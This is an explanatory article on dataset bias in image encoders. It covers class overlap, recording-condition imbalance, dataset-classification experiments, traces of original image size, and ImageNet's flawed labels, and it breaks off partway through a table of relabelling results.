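# Dataset bias in object recognition: how overlapping classes and uneven recording conditions shape what image encoders treat as similar

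## What are dataset bias and an encoder's neighbourhoods?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the part of the visual world it is meant to represent. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced the terms usually used to discuss the problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They found that a simple classifier could tell which of twelve collections a picture came from far more often than chance. They added that no collection is unbiased in the abstract. Bias has to be judged against an observer and a task, because a bird and a person on the same street see different things.

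Much of the early concern about dataset bias was about accuracy, because a program that had learned to recognize cars from one collection of pictures tended to miss cars in another. Bias also has a less visible effect on which pictures a system treats as similar. Most vision systems now contain an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and other software treats pictures with similar lists as similar. The encoder's training images partly determine which pictures get similar lists.

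### From picture to vector

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image encoder turns this grid into an embedding, a vector with the same number of entries for every picture, often hundreds or thousands. The space of all such vectors is called the embedding space. One common encoder design is the vision transformer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how this network cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and then passes information between the squares through many layers. Averaging the resulting vectors, or using one extra summary vector, gives a single embedding for the whole picture.

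When a language model accepts images, the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They compared 70 encoders, each joined to three language models. Developers also often keep the encoder frozen, which means that they don't change its weights after the first training. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, count this as an advantage because one pass through a frozen encoder can serve several tasks. But freezing also preserves any irregularities the embedding space already had, as Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*.

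The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. An image's neighbourhood is the $k$ other images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. To compare whole classes, researchers often average the embeddings of all the images in each class and compute the cosine similarity between these class means.

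### Six pictures and two encoders

In an invented example, two encoders each turn six photographs into vectors of three numbers. The photographs show a beagle, a husky and a truck, each by day and at night. Encoder A gives the beagle by day the vector (8, 6, 1), and encoder B gives it (8, 6, 10). The first two numbers depend on the object and are the same in both encoders. The third depends on the light. It is positive by day and negative at night, and ten times as large in encoder B.

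| Compared with the beagle by day | Vector in A | Cosine in A | Vector in B | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle at night | (8, 6, −1) | 0.98 | (8, 6, −10) | 0.00 |
| Husky by day | (6, 8, 1) | 0.96 | (6, 8, 10) | 0.98 |
| Husky at night | (6, 8, −1) | 0.94 | (6, 8, −10) | −0.02 |
| Truck by day | (8, −6, 1) | 0.29 | (8, −6, 10) | 0.64 |
| Truck at night | (8, −6, −1) | 0.27 | (8, −6, −10) | −0.36 |

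In encoder B, the sum for the truck by day is 8×8 + 6×(−6) + 10×10 = 128. Both vectors have length √200, so their cosine is 128/200, or 0.64.

In encoder A, the beagle's three nearest neighbours are the three other dog pictures, whatever the lighting. Encoder B sorts pictures by lighting first, so it places the beagle by day closer to a truck by day than to the same beagle after dark.

One way to use the vectors is in a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier, which gives an image the label that gets the most votes among the $k$ closest labelled embeddings. In the plain version, which *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses with $k$ at 10 or 20, each neighbour has one vote. *Growing to See* (2026) weights the votes in proportion to $e^{s/0.07}$, where $s$ is the cosine, so a neighbour whose cosine is 0.07 higher counts about 2.7 times as much. Its pool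 of neighbours is the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. If the pool instead contains only the beagle and the husky at night, both labelled "dog", and the truck by day, a k-NN classifier with $k=1$ labels the beagle by day "dog" when it uses encoder A and "truck" when it uses encoder B.

A linear probe would not detect the difference between A and B. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under that name. It freezes the network, takes its vectors $h$, and trains a separate classifier of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ to predict some property from them. (The softmax function turns scores into probabilities.) High accuracy on pictures not used to train the probe means that a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is enough to predict the property. In both encoders, the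 second number is positive for dogs and negative for trucks, and the sign of the third separates day from night. A probe would therefore classify both object and lighting perfectly in either encoder. A probe can establish that an embedding contains information about lighting, but a neighbour test is needed to find out whether lighting decides what counts as similar.

Class means can also hide the problem. Averaging each object's day and night pictures cancels the third number, which leaves the beagle's mean at (8, 6, 0) in both encoders, with a cosine of 0.96 to the husky's and 0.28 to the truck's. If the collection instead had pictures of beagles and trucks only by day and huskies only at night, the beagle's mean in encoder B would have a cosine of 0.64 to the truck's and −0.02 to the husky's.

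Real encoders do have such oversized directions. Yang and colleagues tested a score based on whether images that are neighbours in an encoder also have captions that are neighbours in a language model. The score's average rank correlation with the combined system's performance was only 0.19, but it rose to 0.78 when they first rescaled the embeddings so that no direction dominated. Their result shows that a few dominant directions can largely determine which images are neighbours, but not whether those directions represent lighting or something else.

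Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models simple enough to solve exactly and showed that the cosines between embeddings can be arbitrary. In some of these models, the training objective does not determine a unique set of cosines. They suspect that deep networks have a similar problem, because their training combines several kinds of regularisation (penalties and other techniques that constrain the weights), which can affect the cosines in unintended ways. It is therefore risky to read much into a cosine of 0.64 on its own, or to compare it with a 0.64 from another encoder.

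### Three ways to train an encoder

Ramos and colleagues group the 47 encoders they studied by whether training relied on class labels, captions or images alone.

When an encoder is trained with class labels, a final linear layer turns the embedding into one score per class, and training adjusts the encoder and the layer together to raise the score of the correct class. Alain and Bengio note that this directly trains the encoder to make the classes separable by a weighted sum of the last embedding's values. Pictures with the same label get more similar embeddings because the layer has to produce the same scores from them.

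Training with captions does not need a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder are trained together. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own text, and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ wrong combinations. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion wrong combinations. As a result, images that fit similar texts end up close together.

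In self-supervised training, a network learns without labels by doing a task created from the images themselves. It may have to fill in a hidden patch, or give matching embeddings to two altered copies of one photograph while keeping different photographs distinct. Siméoni and colleagues built DINOv3, a family of encoders from Meta, this way. They argue that the approach suits fields such as medical imaging and astronomy, where images are plentiful but often lack descriptions.

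None of these tasks specifies how an encoder should treat lighting or camera type. The encoder retains information about them if it helps with the task on the training images, so the composition of the dataset affects what it retains.

### Four kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros distinguish four sources of bias. Selection bias arises when collectors favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes, or take whatever an internet keyword search returns. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to photograph a given object in similar ways. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) describe capture bias in terms of the choice of device, viewpoint and lighting.

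Category bias, or label bias, comes from badly defined category names. Nearly identical pictures can have different labels because one annotator uses "grass" where another uses "lawn". Tommasi and colleagues add the reverse case, where one name covers pictures that look quite different.

Negative-set bias is harder to see because it concerns missing pictures. A classifier learns what a car is partly from pictures of other things (the negatives), which represent "the rest of the world" in the dataset. No dataset can include more than a small fraction of everything that is not a car. If it has no vans, for example, a classifier trained on it has not learned to tell vans from cars and may label a van as a car with high confidence. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) defines this bias as the under-representation of a class's negatives in the dataset.

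For an encoder's neighbourhoods, these four can be grouped under two faults, class overlap and metadata imbalance. Class overlap means that two classes share visual appearance, label meaning or even actual images, so their examples are hard to separate. Metadata are facts about how an image was taken or processed, including lighting, viewpoint, camera, resolution and compression, and metadata imbalance is an uneven spread of these conditions.

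Capture bias is an older name for metadata imbalance. Category bias is class overlap, at least where two names could apply to the same pictures. Negative-set bias is also related to overlap, though less directly, because an encoder that never had to separate cars from vans may represent them almost identically, and nobody will notice until vans appear in the data. Selection bias can lead to either metadata imbalance or class overlap. A preference for street scenes affects which objects are in the collection and also the light and distance at which they were photographed.

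Tommasi and colleagues make a similar distinction in statistical terms. They treat capture bias mainly as a shift in the distribution of the images, $p(x)$, and connect category and negative-set bias with a shift in the labels given the images, $p(y\mid x)$. (One of their terms for the shift in the images is "sample selection bias", a narrower use of "selection" than Torralba and Efros's.) The distinction is less clear when recording conditions differ between classes. If nine in ten pictures are taken in daylight, for dogs and trucks alike, the collection is imbalanced overall, but the lighting doesn't help predict the label. If half the pictures are taken by day and half at night, but all the dogs are photographed by day and all the trucks at night, the lighting is balanced overall but predicts the label perfectly. This class-linked imbalance changes $p(y\mid x)$, even though it comes entirely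 from how people took the photographs.

### Predefined neighbourhoods

A trained encoder places every image near some others, even images of classes it never saw in training, such as foxes and buses. Where it places a fox depends on which features it learned to extract and how heavily it weights each one, and training determines both. A predefined neighbourhood is a grouping in embedding space that the make-up of the training set fixed before the encoder was applied to a new task.

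This isn't a standard term in the literature on dataset bias. A similar phrase occurs in metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks so that distance matches a chosen idea of similarity. In *Metric Learning with Adaptive Density Discrimination*, Rippel, Dollar and colleagues (2015) criticise "predefined target neighbourhood structure", in which the designer decides in advance which examples should be neighbours, usually by class label, and each class has to form one tight cluster far from the rest. They argue that this suppresses variation within a class and ignores what different classes have in common, and they propose a method that revises the groups during training. The neighbourhoods that come from dataset bias are also in place early, but they are an unplanned result of which pictures went into the training set.

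A dataset can shape an encoder's neighbourhoods in two ways, the first of which is class overlap. Training strengthens the features that distinguish classes, so two classes that share nearly all their features end up with similar embeddings. A new class that resembles one of them will probably be embedded near both. Labels can also have the opposite effect, pushing the embeddings of similar-looking pictures apart because annotators gave them different names.

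The second route is metadata. If a recording condition tends to accompany a label or a kind of caption, it helps to predict that label or caption, and training can reduce the encoder's error by using it. The condition is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose this explanation even for traces that people can hardly see, such as those left by a camera model or by JPEG compression. They argue that training favours simple signals over complex concepts. Overall imbalance could do damage even without a shortcut, because an encoder trained on almost no night pictures has had few examples from which to learn to match a beagle at night with a beagle by day.

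In the six-picture example, overlap brings the beagle's first two numbers close to the husky's, and a lighting shortcut inflates the third. The two effects may also reinforce each other. When two breeds look almost alike, few visible features separate them, so a difference in lighting between the two sets of photographs becomes more useful to an encoder in training.

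## Can a network tell which dataset an image came from, and what does that show?

In the oldest test for dataset bias, now usually called dataset classification, a researcher mixes images from several collections and trains a classifier to identify which collection each one came from. If all the collections were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could do no better than chance. Classifiers have beaten chance by a wide margin since 2011, but researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to differences in what the collections contain, while others think much of the accuracy comes from traces of image size that people can't see.

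### Twelve collections in 2011

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". They drew 1,000 training images at random from each of twelve collections then in use, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101. They described each image with simple hand-designed features, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or counts of edge patterns, and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. The best version was right 39% of the time on 300 new images per collection, compared with about 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

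Some of this was expected, because some collections specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL VOC had cars from unusual angles. All the pictures were labelled "car", but the collections differed in which cars they contained and how those cars were photographed.

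Torralba and Efros also measured how much such differences affect recognition. They trained classifiers to find pictures containing a car, using one of six collections at a time, and tested each classifier on all six. They scored the results by average precision, which is 100% when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. The average score was 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the other five. A high score on the training collection was a poor guide to performance on the others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

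They expressed the same loss as the relative value of training examples. For detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, one example from the LabelMe dataset was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. They estimated that even modestly improving a detector trained with 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

### Web-scale collections in 2024

Over the following decade, researchers built large collections that they hoped would be more varied and less biased. Liu and He (2024) tried the game on three of these collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. YFCC contains 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. CC has 12 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, and DataComp has a billion such pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Liu and He trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on a million images from each collection. The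 network still correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

They then added three more datasets and tried all twenty ways of choosing three out of six. Accuracy was above 80% for sixteen of the combinations and lowest, at 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl, and the makers of both used CLIP to select images that matched their captions well. These similar collection methods seem to have made the two datasets hard to tell apart.

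A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so the sets had no systematic differences. With up to 10,000 images per set and no random alterations to the images, a network could learn the training labels perfectly, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than chance. With 100,000 images per set, training failed. In the real task, more training images gave higher accuracy on new ones. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

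People find these differences hard to see. Liu and He asked 20 volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, to classify 100 images each, and let them browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. The volunteers averaged 45.4%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Yet a network with only 7,000 parameters, a few thousand times fewer than usual, reached 72.4%. Such a small network probably doesn't understand scenes better than vision researchers do, so the result suggests that at least one useful cue is simple.

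Liu and He nevertheless argued that the networks used more than low-level traces. They corrupted both the training and test images and trained new networks on them. Accuracy was still 75.1% with heavy random noise, 78.1% with strong blur, and 78.4% when the images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They also froze a network trained only to name datasets and fitted a linear probe to its features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probe scored 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and around 70% for good self-supervised encoders. So the network had learned something about objects, but not very much.

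### Content, shape and colour

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the differences between YFCC, CC and DataComp by removing information from the images. They converted every image into reduced forms, such as an outline drawing or a written caption, and trained a separate classifier on each form. With unaltered images, their accuracy was 82.0%, lower than Liu and He's because their training runs were shorter.

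| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
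| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| *Guessing* | *33.3%* |

Nearly every kind of information alone lets a network beat chance by a wide margin. Even average colour helps, mainly because YFCC images are darker than the others. The percentages shouldn't be added together, because the same difference can appear in several rows. For example, whether a scene is outdoors affects the caption, the depth map and the average colour.

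The captions are the best evidence about content because they contain no pixels. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, wrote them, and a text classifier then predicted each image's dataset from the words. Zeng and colleagues also used existing recognition models to list the object types in each image, and a simple logistic regression on these lists alone identified the correct dataset about 52% of the time. Many object types came mostly from one collection. Traffic lights and telephone poles were associated with YFCC, and household goods and digital graphics with CC or DataComp.

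They trace some of this to how people built the collections. Flickr users upload photographs of landscapes, outings and social events. DataComp's makers selected images similar to those in ImageNet, which may be why DataComp has the fewest kinds of object per image and so many products on plain backgrounds. These differences are in content, so an encoder trained on DataComp would have fewer chances to learn about crowded streets than one trained on YFCC.

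The results for outlines, depth and object maps are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues made these maps before cropping and resizing the images to a common size, so a map made from a small image could still carry traces of that size. The autoencoder doesn't rule out such traces either, because a blurred image is likely to stay blurred when a network rebuilds it.

### How original size survives resizing

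Most networks take images of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Liu and He resized and cropped their images to this size, and argued that this prevented the network from directly using differences in resolution or shape between the collections. But resizing still leaves indirect traces of those differences.

Enlarging an image leaves traces because the program can't restore detail that the small image never had. A row of 100 pixels can hold at most 50 cycles of light and dark, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. A row of 224 pixels can hold 112. To fill the longer row, the program uses interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones and leaves the range between 50 and 112 cycles almost empty. An image shrunk from 640 pixels per row can fill that range.

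Interpolation also creates regular relations between neighbouring pixels, which investigators of forged photographs use to find resized areas. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) describes one method, which estimates how likely each pixel is to be a weighted sum of its neighbours. In a resized image, the resulting map has a repeating pattern.

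Shrinking an image leaves a different trace. When an image goes from 640 pixels to 224, each new pixel represents about 2.9 old ones in each direction. From 2,240 pixels, it represents ten. The program should blur the image before shrinking it, with a wider blur for a larger reduction. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that several widely used software libraries applied a blur of fixed width by default. At large reductions, such a program skips most of the old pixels, and fine patterns reappear as false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. Parmar and colleagues shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with three different programs. Hair and glasses looked noisier with two of them, and a standard recognition network produced different internal features for the three versions.

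### Evidence that networks use size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these traces account for most of the success at dataset classification. They measured each image's size as the average of its height and width, and found that each collection had a distinct distribution of sizes. Images around 100 pixels came most often from DataComp, and images around 640 pixels from CC. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks on 10,000 images per collection and reached about the same accuracy as Liu and He. The images the networks misclassified mostly had sizes common in more than one collection.

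That is only a correlation, so the researchers ran three experiments. In one, they generated 1,000 abstract textures at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640, and gave them to networks trained on real photographs. In another, they shrank all images to 112 pixels and enlarged them to 224 before training, to mask traces of earlier resizing. In the third, they shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and trained new networks only on the difference between the result and the original, called the "residual" image.

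| | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 84.21% | 86.53% | 85.01% |
| 100-pixel textures classified as DataComp | 80.8% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| 640-pixel textures classified as CC | 51.0% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy after two-step resizing | 70.91% | 68.36% | 71.64% |
| Accuracy on residual images | 88.46% | 89.37% | 88.87% |

The textures are the most convincing of the three. They contain no objects or scenes, yet ConvNeXt V2 assigned 80.8% of them to DataComp at the small size and only 22.6% at the large one, so size clearly affects the networks' answers. This doesn't show how much size contributes on real photographs, because a network has to give some answer even for a meaningless texture, and may rely on cues that other cues would outweigh in a photograph.

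Two-step resizing lowered accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points. But it also discarded three quarters of the pixels, including some real detail, so the drop isn't due only to removing size traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou also accept that the procedure left some traces behind, so the remaining 71% accuracy can't be attributed to content alone.

The high accuracy on residuals is hard to interpret, partly because the procedure makes an image's original size much more visible than it is in an ordinary resized image. An image smaller than 224 pixels is enlarged in the step meant to shrink it and loses little on the way back, so its residual should be nearly blank. A large image loses a lot of detail, so its residual shows strong edges. Residuals also contain the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had already found that outlines alone give 73.2% accuracy. The result shows that the material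 lost in resizing is enough to identify a dataset, but not that networks trained on ordinary images use the same material.

Even so, the argument against Liu and He's interpretation is strong. Noise, blur and lower resolution would disturb compression marks and colour rounding, but they don't make a 100-pixel original look like a 640-pixel one. Traces of an image's original size would also plausibly explain how the 7,000-parameter network beat human experts.

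### Clusters instead of labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose replacing dataset classification with an examination of how images group together in an embedding space without dataset labels. They argue that a classifier trained on those labels will use any cue that works, so suppressing one cue only leads it to another.

They use DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder from Meta that preceded DINOv3. It is trained to give similar embeddings to differently sized crops of the same picture, which should make it less sensitive to resolution. They compress each embedding to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and then apply $k$-means clustering. This places $k$ centres in the space, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats the last two steps. With $k=3$, they then match the three clusters to the three datasets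 in whichever way labels the most images correctly.

The clusters matched the datasets for 46.95% of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten object classes, the same procedure recovered the classes with 81.80% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct. Larger versions of DINOv2 did much better on CIFAR-10 but no better on the three web collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the high separability earlier work reported "largely vanishes".

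Datasets can differ a great deal in content without forming separate clusters, so this conclusion is too strong. Suppose one dataset has only beagles and cars, and another has only huskies and trucks, all in equal numbers. With $k=2$, the clusters will probably be dogs and vehicles. Each cluster then contains as many images from one dataset as from the other, so clustering scores 50%, which is chance. But anyone who can tell a beagle from a husky and a car from a truck can identify which dataset each image came from.

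Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection and tried every $k$ from 2 to 10. Their score for how much the clusters revealed about the datasets stayed between 6 and 9 out of 100. But ten clusters are very few for collections with thousands of kinds of subject. Their check on indoor scenes used 67 clusters because that collection has 67 classes.

Another of their experiments shows how much clustering can miss. They enlarged DataComp images with a network that adds plausible detail, and tested whether DINOv2's embeddings separated the enlarged versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, about what guessing would give. On the same frozen encoder, a $k$-NN classifier scored 65.27% and a linear probe 76.61%. Saleknia and Sabokrou count this in favour of clustering, since it ignored a difference that has nothing to do with content. But the difference was large enough to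 influence which images were nearest neighbours. Clustering splits images along the largest divisions in the embedding space, so it missed this difference and would also miss a modest difference in content.

A linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings names the right web collection 66.91% of the time, 20 points more than clustering. Some of that must come from size, given that the embeddings contain traces of it. The captions provide a cleaner comparison. Saleknia and Sabokrou treat an image as a pair $(S,N)$, where $S$ is its content and $N$ everything irrelevant to content, such as resolution. If $A_S$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach from content alone, and $T(S)$ is any description that depends only on content, then

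$$\text{accuracy from } T(S)\;\le\;A_S\;\le\;A_{S,N},$$

where $A_{S,N}$ is the best accuracy from the whole image. A description can lose information about content but can't add any. Every accuracy from a description of content is therefore a minimum for $A_S$, and the highest minimum is the informative one. Captions gave 66.1%, so the 46.95% from clustering can't be an estimate of how much the collections differ in content. The captions may leak a little about $N$, for example if LLaVA calls a small image blurry, but it's unlikely that such remarks explain a lead of 33 points over chance.

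The clusters also depend on what DINOv2 treats as similar, which it learned from 142 million selected web images. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their method may miss differences that those images cover poorly. As a check, they used a version of ConvNeXt V2 trained on ImageNet and got 47.34%, in agreement with the DINOv2 result. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to DINOv2, but both encoders learned from web photographs, and the weakness of clustering applies to both.

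The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Among the images that Saleknia and Sabokrou examined in the matching cluster, those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and interiors, those from DataComp mostly showed products and graphics, and those from YFCC mostly showed outdoor scenes. Zeng and colleagues had found much the same pattern. The collections differ in both content and image size, and no experiment so far has cleanly separated how much each contributes to the 84.7% accuracy.

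### What the test can establish

Dataset classification is a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that if two samples of equal size come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy on $n$ new examples is approximately normal with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac{1}{4n}$. The same reasoning for three datasets gives a mean of $\tfrac13$ and a variance of $\tfrac{2}{9n}$. Liu and He tested on 30,000 images, so the standard deviation is 0.27 percentage points. Their accuracy of 84.7% is nearly 190 standard deviations above chance, so the three distributions certainly differ.

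Chance-level accuracy is much less informative, because the classifier may have been too weak or had too few examples. High accuracy doesn't mean the difference is important. Liu and He trained a network to separate ImageNet's validation images from ImageNetV2, a later set whose makers tried to follow the same collection procedure exactly. The images look very similar, but the network was right 81.8% of the time after training on only 8,000 images from each set.

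A network may use cues that people can't see. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which a network identified people in a face collection from a 20-by-20-pixel patch of seemingly blank background. It was right about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. The task was to identify people rather than datasets, but in both cases accuracy alone doesn't show what information the network used. Such effects were strongest in collections photographed under controlled conditions, where all the pictures of one subject may come from the same session.

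The test also can't detect bias that the collections share. If YFCC, CC and DataComp all had the same shortage of photographs taken at night, this wouldn't help the classifier tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues point out that for this reason the method can't assess a single dataset on its own.

The test also doesn't measure how much harm dataset bias does. Measuring that requires training on one collection and testing on another, as Torralba and Efros did. Liu and He repeated this with six modern collections. They trained one encoder on each to match altered copies of the same photograph, then compared the training loss, or error, on new images from all six. On each collection, the encoder trained on it had a lower loss than the other five. On DataComp, for example, the YFCC encoder's loss was 2.668, against 1.772 for the DataComp encoder. An encoder trained on an equal mixture of all six,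 with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss, at 1.871. The gaps confirm that differences between collections affect what an encoder learns, though differences in image size could explain part of the gaps.

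## Why can a training set with equal class sizes still be biased?

A balanced dataset has the same number of images in every class, which keeps a classifier from scoring well by favoring the most common class. For example, a classifier trained on 900 dogs and 100 trucks can score well on similarly imbalanced data by predicting "dog" for ambiguous images. But equal counts don't limit how much the classes resemble one another, how varied each class is, or what else appears in the pictures. ImageNet-1k is close to balanced, and its validation set has exactly 50 images in every class, but its classes still overlap in three ways: two labels can mean the same thing, one picture can contain objects from several classes, and different kinds of things can look alike.

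*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the overlap between ImageNet's classes to how people built the dataset. Its makers took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy. They gathered pictures for each name from the web, then paid crowd workers to confirm that the named object was in the picture. The workers saw only one label at a time, so someone looking at a striped house cat could truthfully confirm either "tabby cat" or "tiger cat", depending on which name had brought up the picture.

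### Labels with overlapping meanings

ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. WordNet defines a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", which also describes a laptop. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images of both classes. It labelled 44.6% of the "laptop" images as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops.

In other cases one class contains another. Indian and African elephants each have a class, but many of them also belong in the class "tusker". Two classes can also merge by accident. In WordNet a "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires, but the pictures collected under that name show sunglasses, which already had their own class.

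The "tiger cat" class has several of these faults. OpenCLIP labelled 57.2% of the class's training images as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and 6.9% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues trust the figure for tigers because tigers are easy to recognise and have their own class. The 6.9% is harder to interpret because OpenCLIP may apply the name "tiger cat" to different animals than WordNet does.

Some classes even share identical pictures. Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each time with a different label. A fixed encoder gives identical pictures identical embeddings, so training cannot separate them. When Kisel and colleagues removed the exact duplicates from the validation set, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.57%.

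### Pictures that contain several classes

One validation picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least eleven other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. Some classes nearly always appear together because one is a part of the other, such as a car wheel and a sports car. Others share a setting, such as a microphone and a stage, or a sea anemone and an anemone fish.

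"Microphone" and "stage" name different objects, but a picture of a singer can show both. Each picture has only one label, which often depends on the search that found it. An encoder trained to label one such picture "microphone" and the next "stage" has to find some difference between the two sets of pictures. That difference could be the framing or the distance to the singer, neither of which is part of what "microphone" means.

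### Different things that look alike

Weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets are different animals, but few people can tell them apart. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the ImageNet validation images of these four classes. The expert confirmed the original label for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets. Each class has 50 images, so this balanced set contains 34 confirmed minks and one confirmed black-footed ferret. Most of the pictures in the black-footed ferret class show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own in ImageNet.

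Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes with problems of meaning or co-occurrence and sorted them into 48 groups. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.47% of validation images in these classes and 86.59% in the others. Part of that gap exists because they looked for problems among classes on which another network had made many errors.

Look-alikes are common in ImageNet because it includes many closely related classes. More than 10% of its images show dog breeds. An early study, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, tested whether categories with related meanings generally look similar. They used the full ImageNet of the time, with 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. For the distance in meaning between categories $S$ and $T$, they took

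$$D(S,T)=2\log p(A)-\log p(S)-\log p(T),$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all images in a category and $A$ is the narrowest category that contains both. The distance is large when only a very broad category covers two narrow ones. By this measure, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish. For visual distance they compared hand-designed summaries of the edges in each part of a picture.

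On average, visual distance grew steadily with distance in meaning. Narrower categories also varied less, with the average spread of a category falling from 0.25 near the top of the hierarchy to 0.20 nine levels further down. Backgrounds explained some of the pattern, because dogs and horses, for example, often appear in similar places. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped the pictures to the objects, visual distance rose faster at first, but beyond a certain distance in meaning all categories looked about equally different.

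These are averages over many pairs, measured with tools that trained encoders have since replaced. Still, they suggest that a dataset of narrow categories from one branch of the hierarchy will usually have classes that look alike, however many images each class has.

### A recount of ImageNet's validation labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count of these problems in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators and divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator working on terriers saw all the terriers together. Before labelling a group, the annotators studied its pictures and wrote a working definition of each class. They then drew a box around every object from an ImageNet class that stood out at first viewing, with suggestions from an object detector and OpenCLIP. In a second pass, still under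 way at publication, they checked their work against suggestions from language models that accept images.

| Result for the 50,000 validation images | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
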